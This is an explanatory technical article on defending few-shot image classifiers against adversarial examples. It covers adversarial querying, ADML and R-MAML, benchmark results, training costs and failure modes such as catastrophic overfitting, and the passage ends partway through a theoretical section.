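# Defending few-shot classifiers against adversarial attacks: adversarial training on sampled tasks, feature denoising, and how these defences fail

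## What is a few-shot classifier, and how is it attacked?

A few-shot classifier is an image classifier that learns to recognise new classes from a handful of labelled images of each, often one or five. Deep networks normally need thousands of labelled images, and a network trained on only five would memorise them. Few-shot methods avoid this by first training a network on many other classes and then reusing the features it learned. They are useful where labels are expensive or examples are scarce, as in recognising a face from a few photographs or identifying a rarely seen animal species.

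Like other image classifiers, few-shot classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough that the classifier mislabels them. Defences for ordinary classifiers rely on large training sets, which a few-shot classifier lacks for the classes it must recognise. Researchers have proposed defences for the few-shot setting since 2018.

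### Tasks, support sets and query sets

A few-shot classifier works on N-way K-shot tasks, also called episodes, each with N classes and K labelled images per class. These N × K images form the support set, from which the classifier learns the task. Further images of the same classes form the query set, which the classifier must label. Most experiments in this field use 5-way tasks with one or five shots, so the support set holds 5 or 25 images, and random guessing gets 20% of the queries right.

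The experimenter generates a benchmark's tasks as needed instead of taking them from a list. For each task, the experimenter draws N classes at random from a pool, draws K images of each class for the support set, and takes the queries from the remaining images of those classes. Training tasks and test tasks come from separate pools with no class in common, so a few-shot classifier is tested on new classes as well as new images, whereas an ordinary image classifier is tested on new images of classes it saw in training.

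Few-shot classification papers tend to use the same few benchmarks. Mini-ImageNet has 100 classes of photographs from ImageNet, each with 600 colour images of 84×84 pixels. The usual split gives 64 classes to training, 16 to validation (for choosing settings) and 20 to testing. *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues, 2018) introduced CIFAR-FS, which splits the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in the same proportions and has smaller images, of 32×32 pixels. Omniglot, which is much easier, contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. Experimenters usually shrink its greyscale images to 28×28 pixels.

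### Backbone and head

Most few-shot classifiers have two parts. The backbone, or feature extractor, is the network that turns an image into a vector of numbers called its features. The head uses the features of the support images to build a classifier for the task.

Meta-learning trains the backbone on sampled tasks. For each task, it fits the head on the support set, measures the loss on the query set, and sends the gradient of that loss back through the fitting of the head to the backbone's weights. The head must therefore be quick to fit, and its fitting must have a usable gradient. After many thousands of tasks, the backbone produces features from which a freshly fitted head tends to classify well. At test time, the backbone usually stays frozen and only the head is fitted.

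*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) proposed ProtoNet, which has one of the simplest possible heads. It averages the feature vectors of each class's support images to get that class's prototype, then assigns each query to the class with the nearest prototype. Training converts the distances into probabilities, with the probability of class k proportional to exp(−‖f(x) − c‖²), where f(x) is the query's feature vector and c is the prototype of class k.

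R2-D2, the learner of Bertinetto and colleagues, replaces the averaging with ridge regression. Stack the support features as the rows of a matrix X and the labels as the rows of Y, with a 1 in the column of the right class and 0 elsewhere. The head is the matrix W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖², and it has an exact formula:

W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y

The matrix to invert has one row per support image. In a 5-way 1-shot task it is 5×5, even though this system represents each Mini-ImageNet image with 72,576 features.

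The head of MetaOptNet is a support vector machine, a linear classifier that places its boundaries as far as possible from the examples on either side. Lee, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*, fit it with a numerical solver and compute the gradient from the conditions that hold at the optimum, so they don't have to differentiate through the solver's steps. They pair it with ResNet-12, a deeper backbone than the four convolutional layers of the original ProtoNet and R2-D2. The trained network labels almost every query correctly in tasks built from the Mini-ImageNet training classes, but only about 79% in 5-shot tasks built from new classes. So even without an attacker, some of what a backbone learns does not transfer to new classes.

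MAML has no fixed division into backbone and head. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, train a set of starting weights θ from which a few gradient steps on the support set lead to a good classifier. One such step is

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

where L is the loss on the support images and α is the step size. Training adjusts θ so that the loss on the queries is low after the steps. Every weight in the network moves, which makes MAML the only learner of the four whose feature extractor can still change when it meets a new task.

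### The budget and the attacks

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any one pixel value may change. In this field ε is usually 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in each colour channel, which is about 3% of the full range.

A change of at most 8/255 is tiny for a single pixel value, but the attacker may change every value in the image. An 84×84 colour image holds 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 values. On a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation can reach √21,168 × 8/255, or about 4.6. Switching about 21 values from 0 to 1 would produce a perturbation of the same length.

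The attacker also chooses the direction of the change, which matters even more. Suppose a class score were a weighted sum of 21,168 pixel values, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Random noise of plus or minus 8/255 per value would typically move the score by about 0.05, because most of the contributions cancel. If each shift instead takes the sign of its weight, nothing cancels, and the score moves by 21,168 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 6.6. Close to a given image, a network's loss behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient as the weights.

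The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this idea in a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here y is the true label. Since the linear picture holds only nearby, one long step may miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

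δ ← clip(δ + γ · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

The clipping cuts back any pixel change that exceeds the budget. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) start from a random δ within the budget and take up to 20 steps of γ = 2/255, stopping as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. Eight such steps can move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, so a limit of 20 leaves the attack enough steps to change direction.

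Natural accuracy is the share of clean queries that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly after a stated attack has perturbed them. Because another attack may succeed where PGD fails, measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on accuracy against the best possible attack. This limit can be far too high when a defence hides useful gradients, a problem called gradient masking.

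### A worked example with two prototypes

Suppose a ProtoNet has two classes, A and B, with two support images each and two-dimensional features. The support features of A are (0, 1) and (2, 1), so its prototype is (1, 1). Those of B are (3, 5) and (5, 5), so its prototype is (4, 5). The two prototypes are 5 units apart.

A query image of class A has the features (2.2, 2.8). Its squared distance is 4.68 to prototype A and 8.08 to prototype B, so the classifier picks A and assigns it a probability of about 97%.

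A perturbation of the pixels that shifts the features 0.4 units straight towards B, by (0.24, 0.32), moves the query to (2.44, 3.12). Its squared distance to A grows to 6.57 and its squared distance to B shrinks to 5.97, so the nearest prototype is now B, and the probability of A drops to about 35%. The shift is less than a tenth of the gap between the prototypes, but it is enough because the boundary runs halfway between them and the query was only 0.34 units from it.

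An attacker could cause the same error without changing the query. B's prototype would become the nearer one if it moved about 0.68 units towards the clean query. Since a prototype is an average, the attacker would have to shift both of B's support images by that distance in feature space, or one of them by twice as much. This takes more work than changing one query, but it also moves the boundary for every later query.

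Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) formally distinguish query attacks from support poisoning in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*. In a query attack, the classifier has already learned its task from clean images, and the attacker perturbs one test image to raise the loss on that image. In support poisoning, the attacker perturbs the labelled images the classifier learns from, to raise the loss on unaltered queries. A query attack requires access to the image awaiting a label, while support poisoning requires access to the data from which the user builds the classifier. Nearly all the defences below address query attacks, and "robust accuracy" means accuracy on perturbed queries with a clean support set unless stated otherwise.

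### Ordinary adversarial training

The standard defence for ordinary classifiers is adversarial training, which trains the network on images perturbed to maximise its current loss. It aims to solve a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over training images (x, y), of max L(θ; x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over all δ within the budget

In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. For each batch of images, the trainer runs the attack against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. With a 7-step attack, each weight update takes about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

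The formula assumes plenty of training images of the classes the network will face, but a few-shot learner has plenty only of other classes. A defender must therefore choose whether to apply the inner maximisation during the earlier training on many classes or during the brief fitting to the new support set. Adversarial querying applies it during the earlier training, by perturbing the queries of sampled training tasks.

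### Undefended learners under attack

Goldblum and colleagues trained three of the learners without any defence and attacked their queries with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives accuracies on 5-way tasks.

| Learner | Mini-ImageNet 1-shot, natural | Mini-ImageNet 5-shot, natural | CIFAR-FS 1-shot, natural | CIFAR-FS 5-shot, natural | Robust, in all four settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 43.26% | 70.23% | 59.56% | 79.66% | 0.00% |
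| R2-D2 | 55.22% | 73.02% | 68.36% | 82.81% | 0.00% |
| MetaOptNet | 60.65% | 78.12% | 70.99% | 84.11% | 0.00% |

Each figure is calculated from 150,000 test images, so 0.00% means that the classifier got at most seven right under attack. Random guessing would have got 30,000 right. The attack pushes each query across a boundary into a wrong class, rather than just making its features uninformative. Going from one support image per class to five raises natural accuracy by between 13 and 27 percentage points but does not measurably improve robust accuracy.

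The attacker also does not need the victim model's gradients. In another test on 5-shot CIFAR-FS, the same team computed the perturbations on a different network, an adversarially trained ResNet-12, and gave the altered images to an undefended R2-D2. R2-D2's accuracy was again 0.00%.

Few-shot classifiers look much more robust under weaker attacks. In *Adversarial Meta-Learning*, Yin, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked MAML on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet with one-step FGSM, and its accuracy fell from 61.45% to 36.65%. Matching Networks, a relative of ProtoNet that compares a query with the individual support images, fell from 55.99% to 33.73%. When Goldblum and colleagues ran 20-step PGD against their own ordinary MAML model, accuracy fell from 60.25% to 0.03%. Part of the difference may come from the perturbation budget, since Yin and colleagues set ε to 2 without giving the pixel scale. If they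 meant 2 out of 255, their budget was a quarter of the one Goldblum and colleagues used. Either way, 37% accuracy under FGSM is not evidence that a learner would withstand PGD.

### Why a few support images cannot repair the backbone

MetaOptNet scored 0.00% under attack, even though it fits each new task with a support vector machine that seeks the widest margin between classes. This is early evidence that a defender may not be able to leave the compute-intensive earlier training unchanged and add robustness only while fitting the new task.

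The head decides where the boundary lies, but the backbone alone determines how far a given pixel perturbation moves the features. If the two prototypes in the example are 5 units apart, a query exactly on its own prototype is 2.5 units from the boundary. If a perturbation of 8/255 can move its features 3 units towards the other prototype, even this query is misclassified. More support images would locate the prototypes more accurately, but the perturbation would move the features just as far. A wide-margin head can at best put the boundary midway between the prototypes. Rescaling the features does not help either, because it multiplies the gap between prototypes and the movement of the features by the same factor.

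This argument doesn't apply to MAML, because its gradient steps change the whole network. Goldblum and colleagues therefore tried adversarial training at test time on an ordinary MAML model, perturbing the support images with 7-step PGD while the model adapted to them. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, robust accuracy rose only from 0.03% to 1.55%, while natural accuracy fell by nearly half, from 60.25% to 32.45%. With one shot, robust accuracy reached only 0.20%.

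The same procedure looks far better on Omniglot, where it raised robust accuracy on 5-shot tasks from 82.28% to 87.94% without reducing natural accuracy. But the undefended model was already hard to fool there. The images are small and simple, and if the budget is again 8/255, a perturbation of a 28×28 greyscale image has a Euclidean length of at most 0.9, compared with 4.6 on Mini-ImageNet. The Omniglot result is therefore weak evidence about how well the procedure works on photographs.

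The failure on Mini-ImageNet is most likely due to the small amount of data used for adversarial fine-tuning. Adversarial training makes a network's predictions more stable around its training images, and with enough images this stability may extend to new ones. A 5-way 5-shot support set has only 25 images, on which MAML takes ten gradient steps. The earlier training used 38,400 images, 600 from each of 64 classes, and did not penalise features that change sharply when pixels change slightly. Goldblum and colleagues tried only one recipe for adversarial fine-tuning. A longer or gentler one might do somewhat better, but it would still have to use 25 images to correct a sensitivity that the backbone learned from more than a thousand times as many.

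## How does adversarial training on sampled tasks work?

Adversarial training on sampled tasks applies the attack during the earlier training, when the learner has tens of thousands of images instead of 25. The trainer still draws small tasks from the training classes, but perturbs some of each task's images before computing the loss. The methods differ mainly in which images the trainer perturbs and how much weight it gives the loss on clean images.

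### ADML and its crossed updates

Yin and colleagues proposed the first of these methods, ADML (ADversarial Meta-Learner), as a variant of MAML. For a 5-way 5-shot training task, ADML takes the 25 clean support images and makes an attacked copy of each with one-step FGSM. It then adapts the starting weights θ twice, once to each set:

θ_clean = θ − α∇L(θ; clean supports)

θ_adv = θ − α∇L(θ; attacked supports)

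Next, it draws 75 queries from the same five classes and makes attacked copies of those too. It tests each adapted model on the opposite kind of query, and updates the starting weights after each test:

θ ← θ − β∇L(θ_adv; clean queries)

θ ← θ − β∇L(θ_clean; attacked queries)

In both updates, the gradient passes back through the adaptation step to θ, as in ordinary MAML. The first update moves θ towards starting weights that can still label clean images correctly after adapting to attacked ones. The second moves θ towards weights that can label attacked images correctly after adapting to clean ones, as in a query attack.

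Yin and colleagues compared ADML, which uses this crossing, with a simpler baseline, MAML-AD, which mixes clean and attacked images in both the support set and the query set. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, MAML-AD classified 52.07% of FGSM-attacked queries correctly after adapting to attacked supports, but only 41.65% after adapting to clean ones. It did well mainly when the supports and queries were both clean or both attacked. ADML scored 55.27% with attacked supports and 57.03% with clean ones.

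However, one comparison casts doubt on ADML's robustness. On 5-shot tasks from CIFAR-100, its accuracy under FGSM was 65.68% when ε was 2, the value used in training, but only 59.15% when ε was 0.2. Every perturbation allowed at ε = 0.2 is also allowed at ε = 2, so the best attack at ε = 2 must do at least as much damage. FGSM must therefore have missed effective perturbations at ε = 2, where the true robust accuracy was probably no higher than 59%.

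Goldblum and colleagues later reimplemented ADML and attacked it with 20-step PGD at 8/255. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, its natural accuracy was 47.75% and its robust accuracy was 18.49%. That robust accuracy is lower than the 20% a classifier would get on a 5-way task, under any attack, by giving every query the same label.

### Adversarial querying

Adversarial querying (AQ), the method of Goldblum and colleagues, leaves the support images clean and perturbs only the queries. Write A(θ, S) for the model that results from fitting a learner with weights θ to a support set S. AQ then aims to

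minimise over θ the average, over sampled tasks, of max L(A(θ, S); x + δ, y)

where (x, y) is a query with its label and the maximum runs over all δ within the budget. This is the min-max problem of ordinary adversarial training with one change: the attacked model is the one fitted to the task. Each round of training has four steps.

1. Sample a task from the training classes.
2. Fit the head to the clean supports or, with MAML, adapt the whole network to them.
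3. Perturb the queries with PGD to raise the loss of the fitted model.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed queries and send its gradient back through the fitting step to the weights θ.

In the ProtoNet example with prototypes at (1, 1) and (4, 5), attacking the query increases its effect on training. The classifier gave the clean query a 97% probability of belonging to its true class A, so the loss was −ln 0.97, or about 0.03. The attack reduced this probability to 35% and raised the loss to about 1.04. The gradient with respect to the query's features is proportional to one minus the probability of the true class, so it is about 20 times larger for the attacked query. Ordinary training uses the clean query, which would barely change the backbone.

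The gradient changes the backbone in two ways. It pushes the attacked query's features away from prototype B and towards prototype A. Because step 4 differentiates through the fitting, it also moves prototype A towards the attacked query and prototype B away from it. A prototype is an average of support features, so moving it requires the backbone to change how it represents the support images. In R2-D2, the gradient also changes the support features X, through the ridge regression formula that computes the head W from them.

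AQ works with any learner whose fitting step has a usable gradient. Goldblum and colleagues obtained these accuracies with it, again under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Learner trained with AQ | Mini-ImageNet 1-shot, natural / robust | Mini-ImageNet 5-shot, natural / robust | CIFAR-FS 1-shot, natural / robust | CIFAR-FS 5-shot, natural / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 33.31% / 17.69% | 52.04% / 27.99% | 42.33% / 26.48% | 63.53% / 40.11% |
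| R2-D2 | 37.91% / 20.59% | 57.87% / 31.52% | 52.38% / 32.33% | 69.25% / 44.80% |
| MetaOptNet | 43.74% / 18.37% | 60.71% / 28.08% | 53.27% / 30.74% | 71.07% / 43.79% |

Without AQ, every robust accuracy in this table was 0.00%. With AQ, R2-D2 correctly labels almost a third of attacked queries and more than half of clean ones on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet. Restarting PGD from 20 random points lowered its robust accuracy there by only about one point. AQ was also more robust in nearly every comparison than fitting the same head on an ordinary adversarially trained backbone.

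With one image per class, AQ has shown no useful robustness at 8/255 on Mini-ImageNet. A classifier that ignores its input would score 20%. ProtoNet and MetaOptNet score less than that, and R2-D2 exceeds it by only 0.59 points. MAML trained with AQ scores 17.9%, and it labels only 21.42% of clean queries correctly. AQ does better on the smaller images of CIFAR-FS, where all three learners in the table score 6 to 12 points above 20%.

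### One objective for several methods

Wang, Xu and colleagues set out a more general objective in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2021). Their framework, R-MAML, adds a robust loss to each of MAML's two stages with its own weight:

minimise over θ the average, over tasks, of L(θ′; queries) + γ_out · R(θ′; queries)

where θ′ minimises L(θ′; supports) + γ_in · R(θ′; supports), starting from θ

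Here L is the loss on clean images, and R is the highest loss that a perturbation within the budget can cause. When γ_in and γ_out are both zero, this is the ordinary MAML objective. A positive γ_in adds adversarial training on the support images during adaptation, and a positive γ_out adds it on the queries.

AQ is the case with γ_in = 0 and an extremely large γ_out. Dividing the outer objective by γ_out gives L/γ_out + R, which has the same minimiser θ. As γ_out grows, the clean term shrinks towards zero and only the loss on attacked queries remains. ADML does not fit the formula exactly, because it adapts two models and computes each one's loss on the other's queries.

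In *Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) had already used the version with clean supports and equal weights on clean and attacked queries. They trained DN4, a few-shot learner that keeps the feature vectors from every position of the backbone's final feature map instead of merging them into one vector per image. DN4 compares a query's vectors, called local descriptors, with those of the supports.

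They then added two terms that penalise differences between a clean query and its attacked copy. The feature term is

(μ − μ′)ᵀ Σ_S⁻¹ (μ − μ′) + ‖Σ_S^(−1/2) (Σ − Σ′) Σ_S^(−1/2)‖²

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the clean query's descriptors, μ′ and Σ′ are those of the attacked copy, and Σ_S is the covariance of all the support descriptors in the task. The last of these sets the scale. If the attack shifts the mean by 0.2 along a direction in which the support descriptors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is 4. The same shift along a direction with a standard deviation of 1 costs only 0.04. A shift therefore counts for more where it is large compared with the task's own variation. The second added term is simpler: the squared difference between the class scores of the two copies.

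In a test on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet with FGSM at the largest budget, the basic method had a natural accuracy of 67.30% and a robust accuracy of 32.89%. Adding only the feature term changed these to 68.22% and 32.91%. Adding only the class-score term raised robust accuracy to 36.96% and lowered natural accuracy by about one point. With both terms, natural accuracy was 67.27% and robust accuracy was 37.34%. Nearly all of the added robustness therefore came from comparing class scores, while the more elaborate feature term mainly improved accuracy on clean images.

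The attacks in these tests were mild. The largest budget allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6/255. Li and colleagues also used PGD, but at this budget their formula gives only about three steps of 1/255 each. Three steps are barely enough to move a pixel to the edge of its allowed range, so the attack has almost no chance to correct a step in the wrong direction.

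### Which images to perturb and which layers to refit

AQ perturbs only queries because a defender wants the model to have a low loss on attacked queries at test time, after fitting to clean supports. Perturbing the supports as well roughly doubles the number of attacks to compute. Goldblum and colleagues used MAML to test whether this improves robustness. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, perturbing both lowered robust accuracy from 23.07% to 22.55% and natural accuracy from 33.45% to 29.98%. With one shot, it raised robust accuracy from 17.9% to 19.07%, but both figures are below the 20% that a constant answer would achieve.

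Perturbing the supports in training can also make a learner depend on perturbed supports at test time. On 5-shot Omniglot, MAML trained on attacked supports and queries had a robust accuracy of 77.73% when it adapted to clean supports, lower than the 82.28% of undefended MAML. Its robust accuracy rose to 95.65% when the test supports were attacked too. AQ reached 95.85% with clean supports. This dependence is not general, since attacking the test supports on Mini-ImageNet raised robust accuracy by only half a point.

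Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion about supports at a smaller budget. On 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, robust accuracy was nearly equal with and without adversarial training on the supports, across test budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. After adversarial training on the queries had made the model robust, adversarial training on the supports at test time raised robust accuracy only from 22.9% to 23.5%. *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification* (2022) reports a similar test, in which fitting a linear head to attacked examples of the new classes lowered performance.

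The evidence on how much of the network to refit is less consistent. Ordinary MAML adapts every layer to the support examples, so clean examples could undo some of the robustness from earlier training. Goldblum and colleagues trained a version that adapts only the last layer, both in training and at test time. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, it reached 25.15% robust accuracy and 40.06% natural accuracy, compared with 23.07% and 33.45% for the version that adapts all layers.

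Wang and colleagues made the same change to R-MAML and found no such gain. Natural accuracy fell from 40.9% to 37.46%, and robust accuracy barely moved, from 22.9% to 22.7%. Their experiment used one shot instead of five, a budget of 2/255 instead of 8/255, and a loss that still included clean queries. Any of these could explain the difference. Freezing the early layers takes less compute in both cases, but it made the learner more robust in only one of the two experiments.

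### Which head to fit

R2-D2 had the highest robust accuracy of the three learners in every setting, although MetaOptNet has a deeper backbone. To separate the effects of the head and the backbone, Goldblum and colleagues trained all three heads with AQ on R2-D2's backbone. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, ridge regression reached 31.52% robust accuracy, prototypes 28.39% and the support vector machine 24.68%. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, the same heads reached 44.80%, 40.59% and 41.90%, respectively.

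Ridge regression therefore seems to be the better choice under attack. With the same backbone and no adversarial training, ridge regression and the support vector machine have nearly identical natural accuracy (73.02% and 73.15%), so the gap appears only with AQ. Goldblum and colleagues did not identify a mechanism. They did not search for the best training settings either, but their settings came partly from MetaOptNet, which should have favoured the support vector machine if anything.

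### One-step attacks and the risk of collapse

PGD computes a gradient at every step, so a one-step attack saves time. Wang and colleagues replaced the 10-step PGD in R-MAML's training with FGSM from a random starting point. Accuracy on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet barely changed, with natural accuracy going from 40.9% to 40.82% and robust accuracy under 10-step PGD from 22.9% to 23.04%. However, the perturbation budget was only 2/255. The loss is close to linear over such a short range, so a single step finds a perturbation close to the worst one.

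At larger budgets, one-step training can fail suddenly. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure "catastrophic overfitting" in ordinary classifiers, in which accuracy under PGD drops to 0%, even on the training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) documents this in an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around the 13th pass through the data, accuracy under PGD plunged while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped. Anyone measuring only FGSM accuracy would have thought the defence had improved.

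One explanation is that FGSM's single large step ends near the edge of the budget, so training lowers the loss there but does not stop it from rising at smaller perturbations. In an experiment in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), the loss around a collapsed example was highest in the middle of the budget. FGSM steps over such a peak, while PGD's shorter steps can find it. ADML's results on CIFAR-100 fit this pattern, since the smaller of two FGSM perturbations did more damage, but they do not prove that ADML had collapsed.

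A random start reduces the risk of collapse but doesn't remove it. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that training with a random start still collapses at larger budgets. They avoided the collapse by adding stronger noise before the single step and not clipping the result back to the budget. A trainer can also run PGD on a small batch during training and stop when accuracy against that attack falls.

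Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the loss of features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network has learned to respond to a hidden trigger in the image.

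Few studies have tested whether one-step training collapses in few-shot learners. Wang and colleagues used it on CIFAR-FS with ε set to 8. Under 10-step PGD, their four-layer network kept 26.15% robust accuracy with one shot and 32.62% with five, so it evidently did not collapse. On Mini-ImageNet they trained only at 2/255 and 4/255, so their experiments do not show whether one-step training is safe at 8/255 on larger images.

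### How much longer training takes

On a simple count of gradient computations, AQ with an n-step attack should take n + 1 times as long as ordinary meta-learning, or eight times as long with seven steps. The measured increase is smaller. On four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, Goldblum and colleagues recorded these times per epoch:

| Learner | Ordinary training | AQ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 0.047 hours | 0.065 hours | 1.4 |
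| R2-D2 | 0.067 hours | 0.182 hours | 2.7 |
| MetaOptNet | 0.326 hours | 1.543 hours | 4.7 |

Over 60 epochs of training, R2-D2 would need about 11 hours instead of 4, and MetaOptNet about 93 instead of 20. The ratios are probably smaller partly because PGD repeats only some of the work. The attack keeps the fitted head fixed and recomputes only the queries, so its later steps don't process the supports or fit the head again. It can also stop early on queries that the model already mislabels. Loading images takes the same time with or without an attack, which matters most for a small network such as ProtoNet's.

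MAML shows an even smaller increase because its ordinary training is already slow. Wang and colleagues measured 42 minutes per epoch for MAML, 52 for AQ and 54 for R-MAML with 10-step PGD, although the simple count predicts an elevenfold increase. One-step training took 44 minutes, and adapting only the last layer took 36. One-step training therefore saves less than a fifth of R-MAML's training time, which is a small saving given that it carries some risk of collapse. It would save more for MetaOptNet, whose training time nearly quintuples under AQ.

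### The loss of natural accuracy

AQ lowers the clean-image accuracy of all three learners by 10 to 18 points compared with training without attacks, except for a larger drop with MAML on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet. There, R2-D2 falls from 73.02% to 57.87% and MAML from 60.25% to 33.45%, well below ADML's 47.75%. With MAML, AQ is more robust than ADML but less accurate on clean images. It beats ADML on both measures only when it uses a better learner.

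R-MAML keeps some weight on the clean loss to limit this damage. With γ_out at 0.2, the attacked queries carry only a sixth of the total weight. Wang and colleagues also tried two other losses. One was TRADES, which trains on clean labels and penalises any difference between the predictions for a clean image and its attacked copy. The other was contrastive learning, which adds a term that pulls together the features of altered versions of one image, such as crops, rotations and attacked copies, and pushes apart those of different images. These are their results on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet with a four-layer network:

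| Training | Natural | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 43.6% | 3.17% |
| AQ | 29.6% | 24.9% |
| R-MAML, one-step attack | 40.82% | 23.04% |
| R-MAML with TRADES | 39.06% | 23.56% |
| R-MAML with TRADES and extra unlabelled images | 37.1% | 25.51% |
| R-MAML with contrastive learning | 38.60% | 26.81% |

The contrastive version beats AQ by nine points on clean images and two on attacked ones. It also uses TRADES as its robust loss, so the contrastive term does not account for the whole gain. Wang and colleagues trained and tested on Mini-ImageNet with an attack budget of 2/255, a quarter of what Goldblum and colleagues used, so these figures cannot be compared with AQ's results at 8/255.

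CIFAR-FS allows a rougher comparison, because both groups set ε to 8 there. The contrastive version of R-MAML reached 57.95% natural and 35.30% robust accuracy with five shots. R2-D2 trained with plain AQ reached 69.25% and 44.80%, even though it was tested against an attack with twice as many steps. The networks and training settings differed, but a gap of about ten points on both measures suggests that the choice of learner matters more than these refinements of the loss.

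Goldblum and colleagues had less success when they trained R2-D2 with TRADES instead of AQ's loss. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, their best setting raised robust accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered natural accuracy by 7.8. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points and natural accuracy fell by 6.4. With the heaviest penalty, natural accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet fell sharply to 34.29%, and robust accuracy to 22.04%. These are almost the same as the 1-shot figures for that setting, 34.27% and 22.00%, so the sharp drop may be a reporting error.

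Duan, Kang and colleagues retrained the MAML-based methods in a single setup for *Rethinking the Number of Shots in Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2022), with equal weights on R-MAML's clean and attacked losses. They used 10-step PGD with ε set to 2 and a four-layer network on Mini-ImageNet:

| Training | 1-shot, natural / robust | 5-shot, natural / robust |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 45.00% / 0.60% | 58.64% / 1.72% |
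| ADML | 37.77% / 27.15% | 56.02% / 35.90% |
| AQ | 34.69% / 28.08% | 52.66% / 37.21% |
| R-MAML, equal weights | 37.16% / 27.87% | 55.85% / 36.30% |
| R-MAML, equal weights, six training shots | 43.82% / 26.71% | 57.03% / 35.84% |

In this setup R-MAML and ADML are nearly indistinguishable, and R-MAML's lead over AQ in 1-shot natural accuracy shrinks from about 11 points to 2.5. The equal weights can explain only part of this change. R-MAML's natural accuracy is about four points lower here than in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but AQ's is five points higher. A reported lead can therefore depend substantially on how researchers retrain the older method.

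Duan and colleagues propose training on tasks with more support images than the learner will have at test time (last row). For 1-shot test tasks, training with six shots recovers almost all of the natural accuracy that R-MAML lost, but lowers robust accuracy by 1.2 points. The benefit is much smaller for 5-shot test tasks.

They arrived at this remedy by counting how many principal components, or independent directions of variation, account for 90% of the variance in the features of clean images. With one training shot, MAML needed 80 components and robust MAML only 22. With six shots, robust MAML needed 86. They argue that adversarial training leaves fewer directions for telling new classes apart, and that extra shots restore some of them. The 1-shot accuracies fit this explanation well. But with five shots, robust MAML has 71 components to MAML's 157, yet its natural accuracy is only three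 points lower, so the number of components can be at most part of the explanation.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) trains a classifier to identify the modulation type of radio signals, using tasks that differ in their attacks instead of their classes. Each task pairs one attack method with one substitute model, which is used to compute the perturbations. This is meant to help the classifier adapt to an unfamiliar attack after seeing a few examples of it. AQ, by comparison, trains against one attack and has to adapt to unfamiliar classes.

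*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) is a theoretical study that bears more directly on AQ. It analyses a simplified transformer that receives a few labelled examples and a query, and predicts the query's label without changing its weights. The labelled examples serve as the support set. As in AQ, they stay clean during training while an attacker perturbs the query, and the loss is averaged over many tasks.

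In these tasks, the inputs of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and the classes lie in different directions from task to task. Kumano proved that a deep enough transformer trained this way approaches the lowest possible error under attack on every new task as the number of labelled examples grows. Ordinary training cannot achieve this, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The result supports AQ's central idea that a learner can acquire robustness across tasks and apply it to a new one using only clean examples. It does not cover image networks, whose data are far less regular.

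The theory also shows that some loss of natural accuracy is unavoidable in this setting. Let μ be the mean of the positive class and Σ the covariance of the inputs, with the negative class centred at −μ. The best classifier for clean inputs is a weighted sum with weights Σ⁻¹μ. The best classifier under attack uses the weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ grows with the attack budget.

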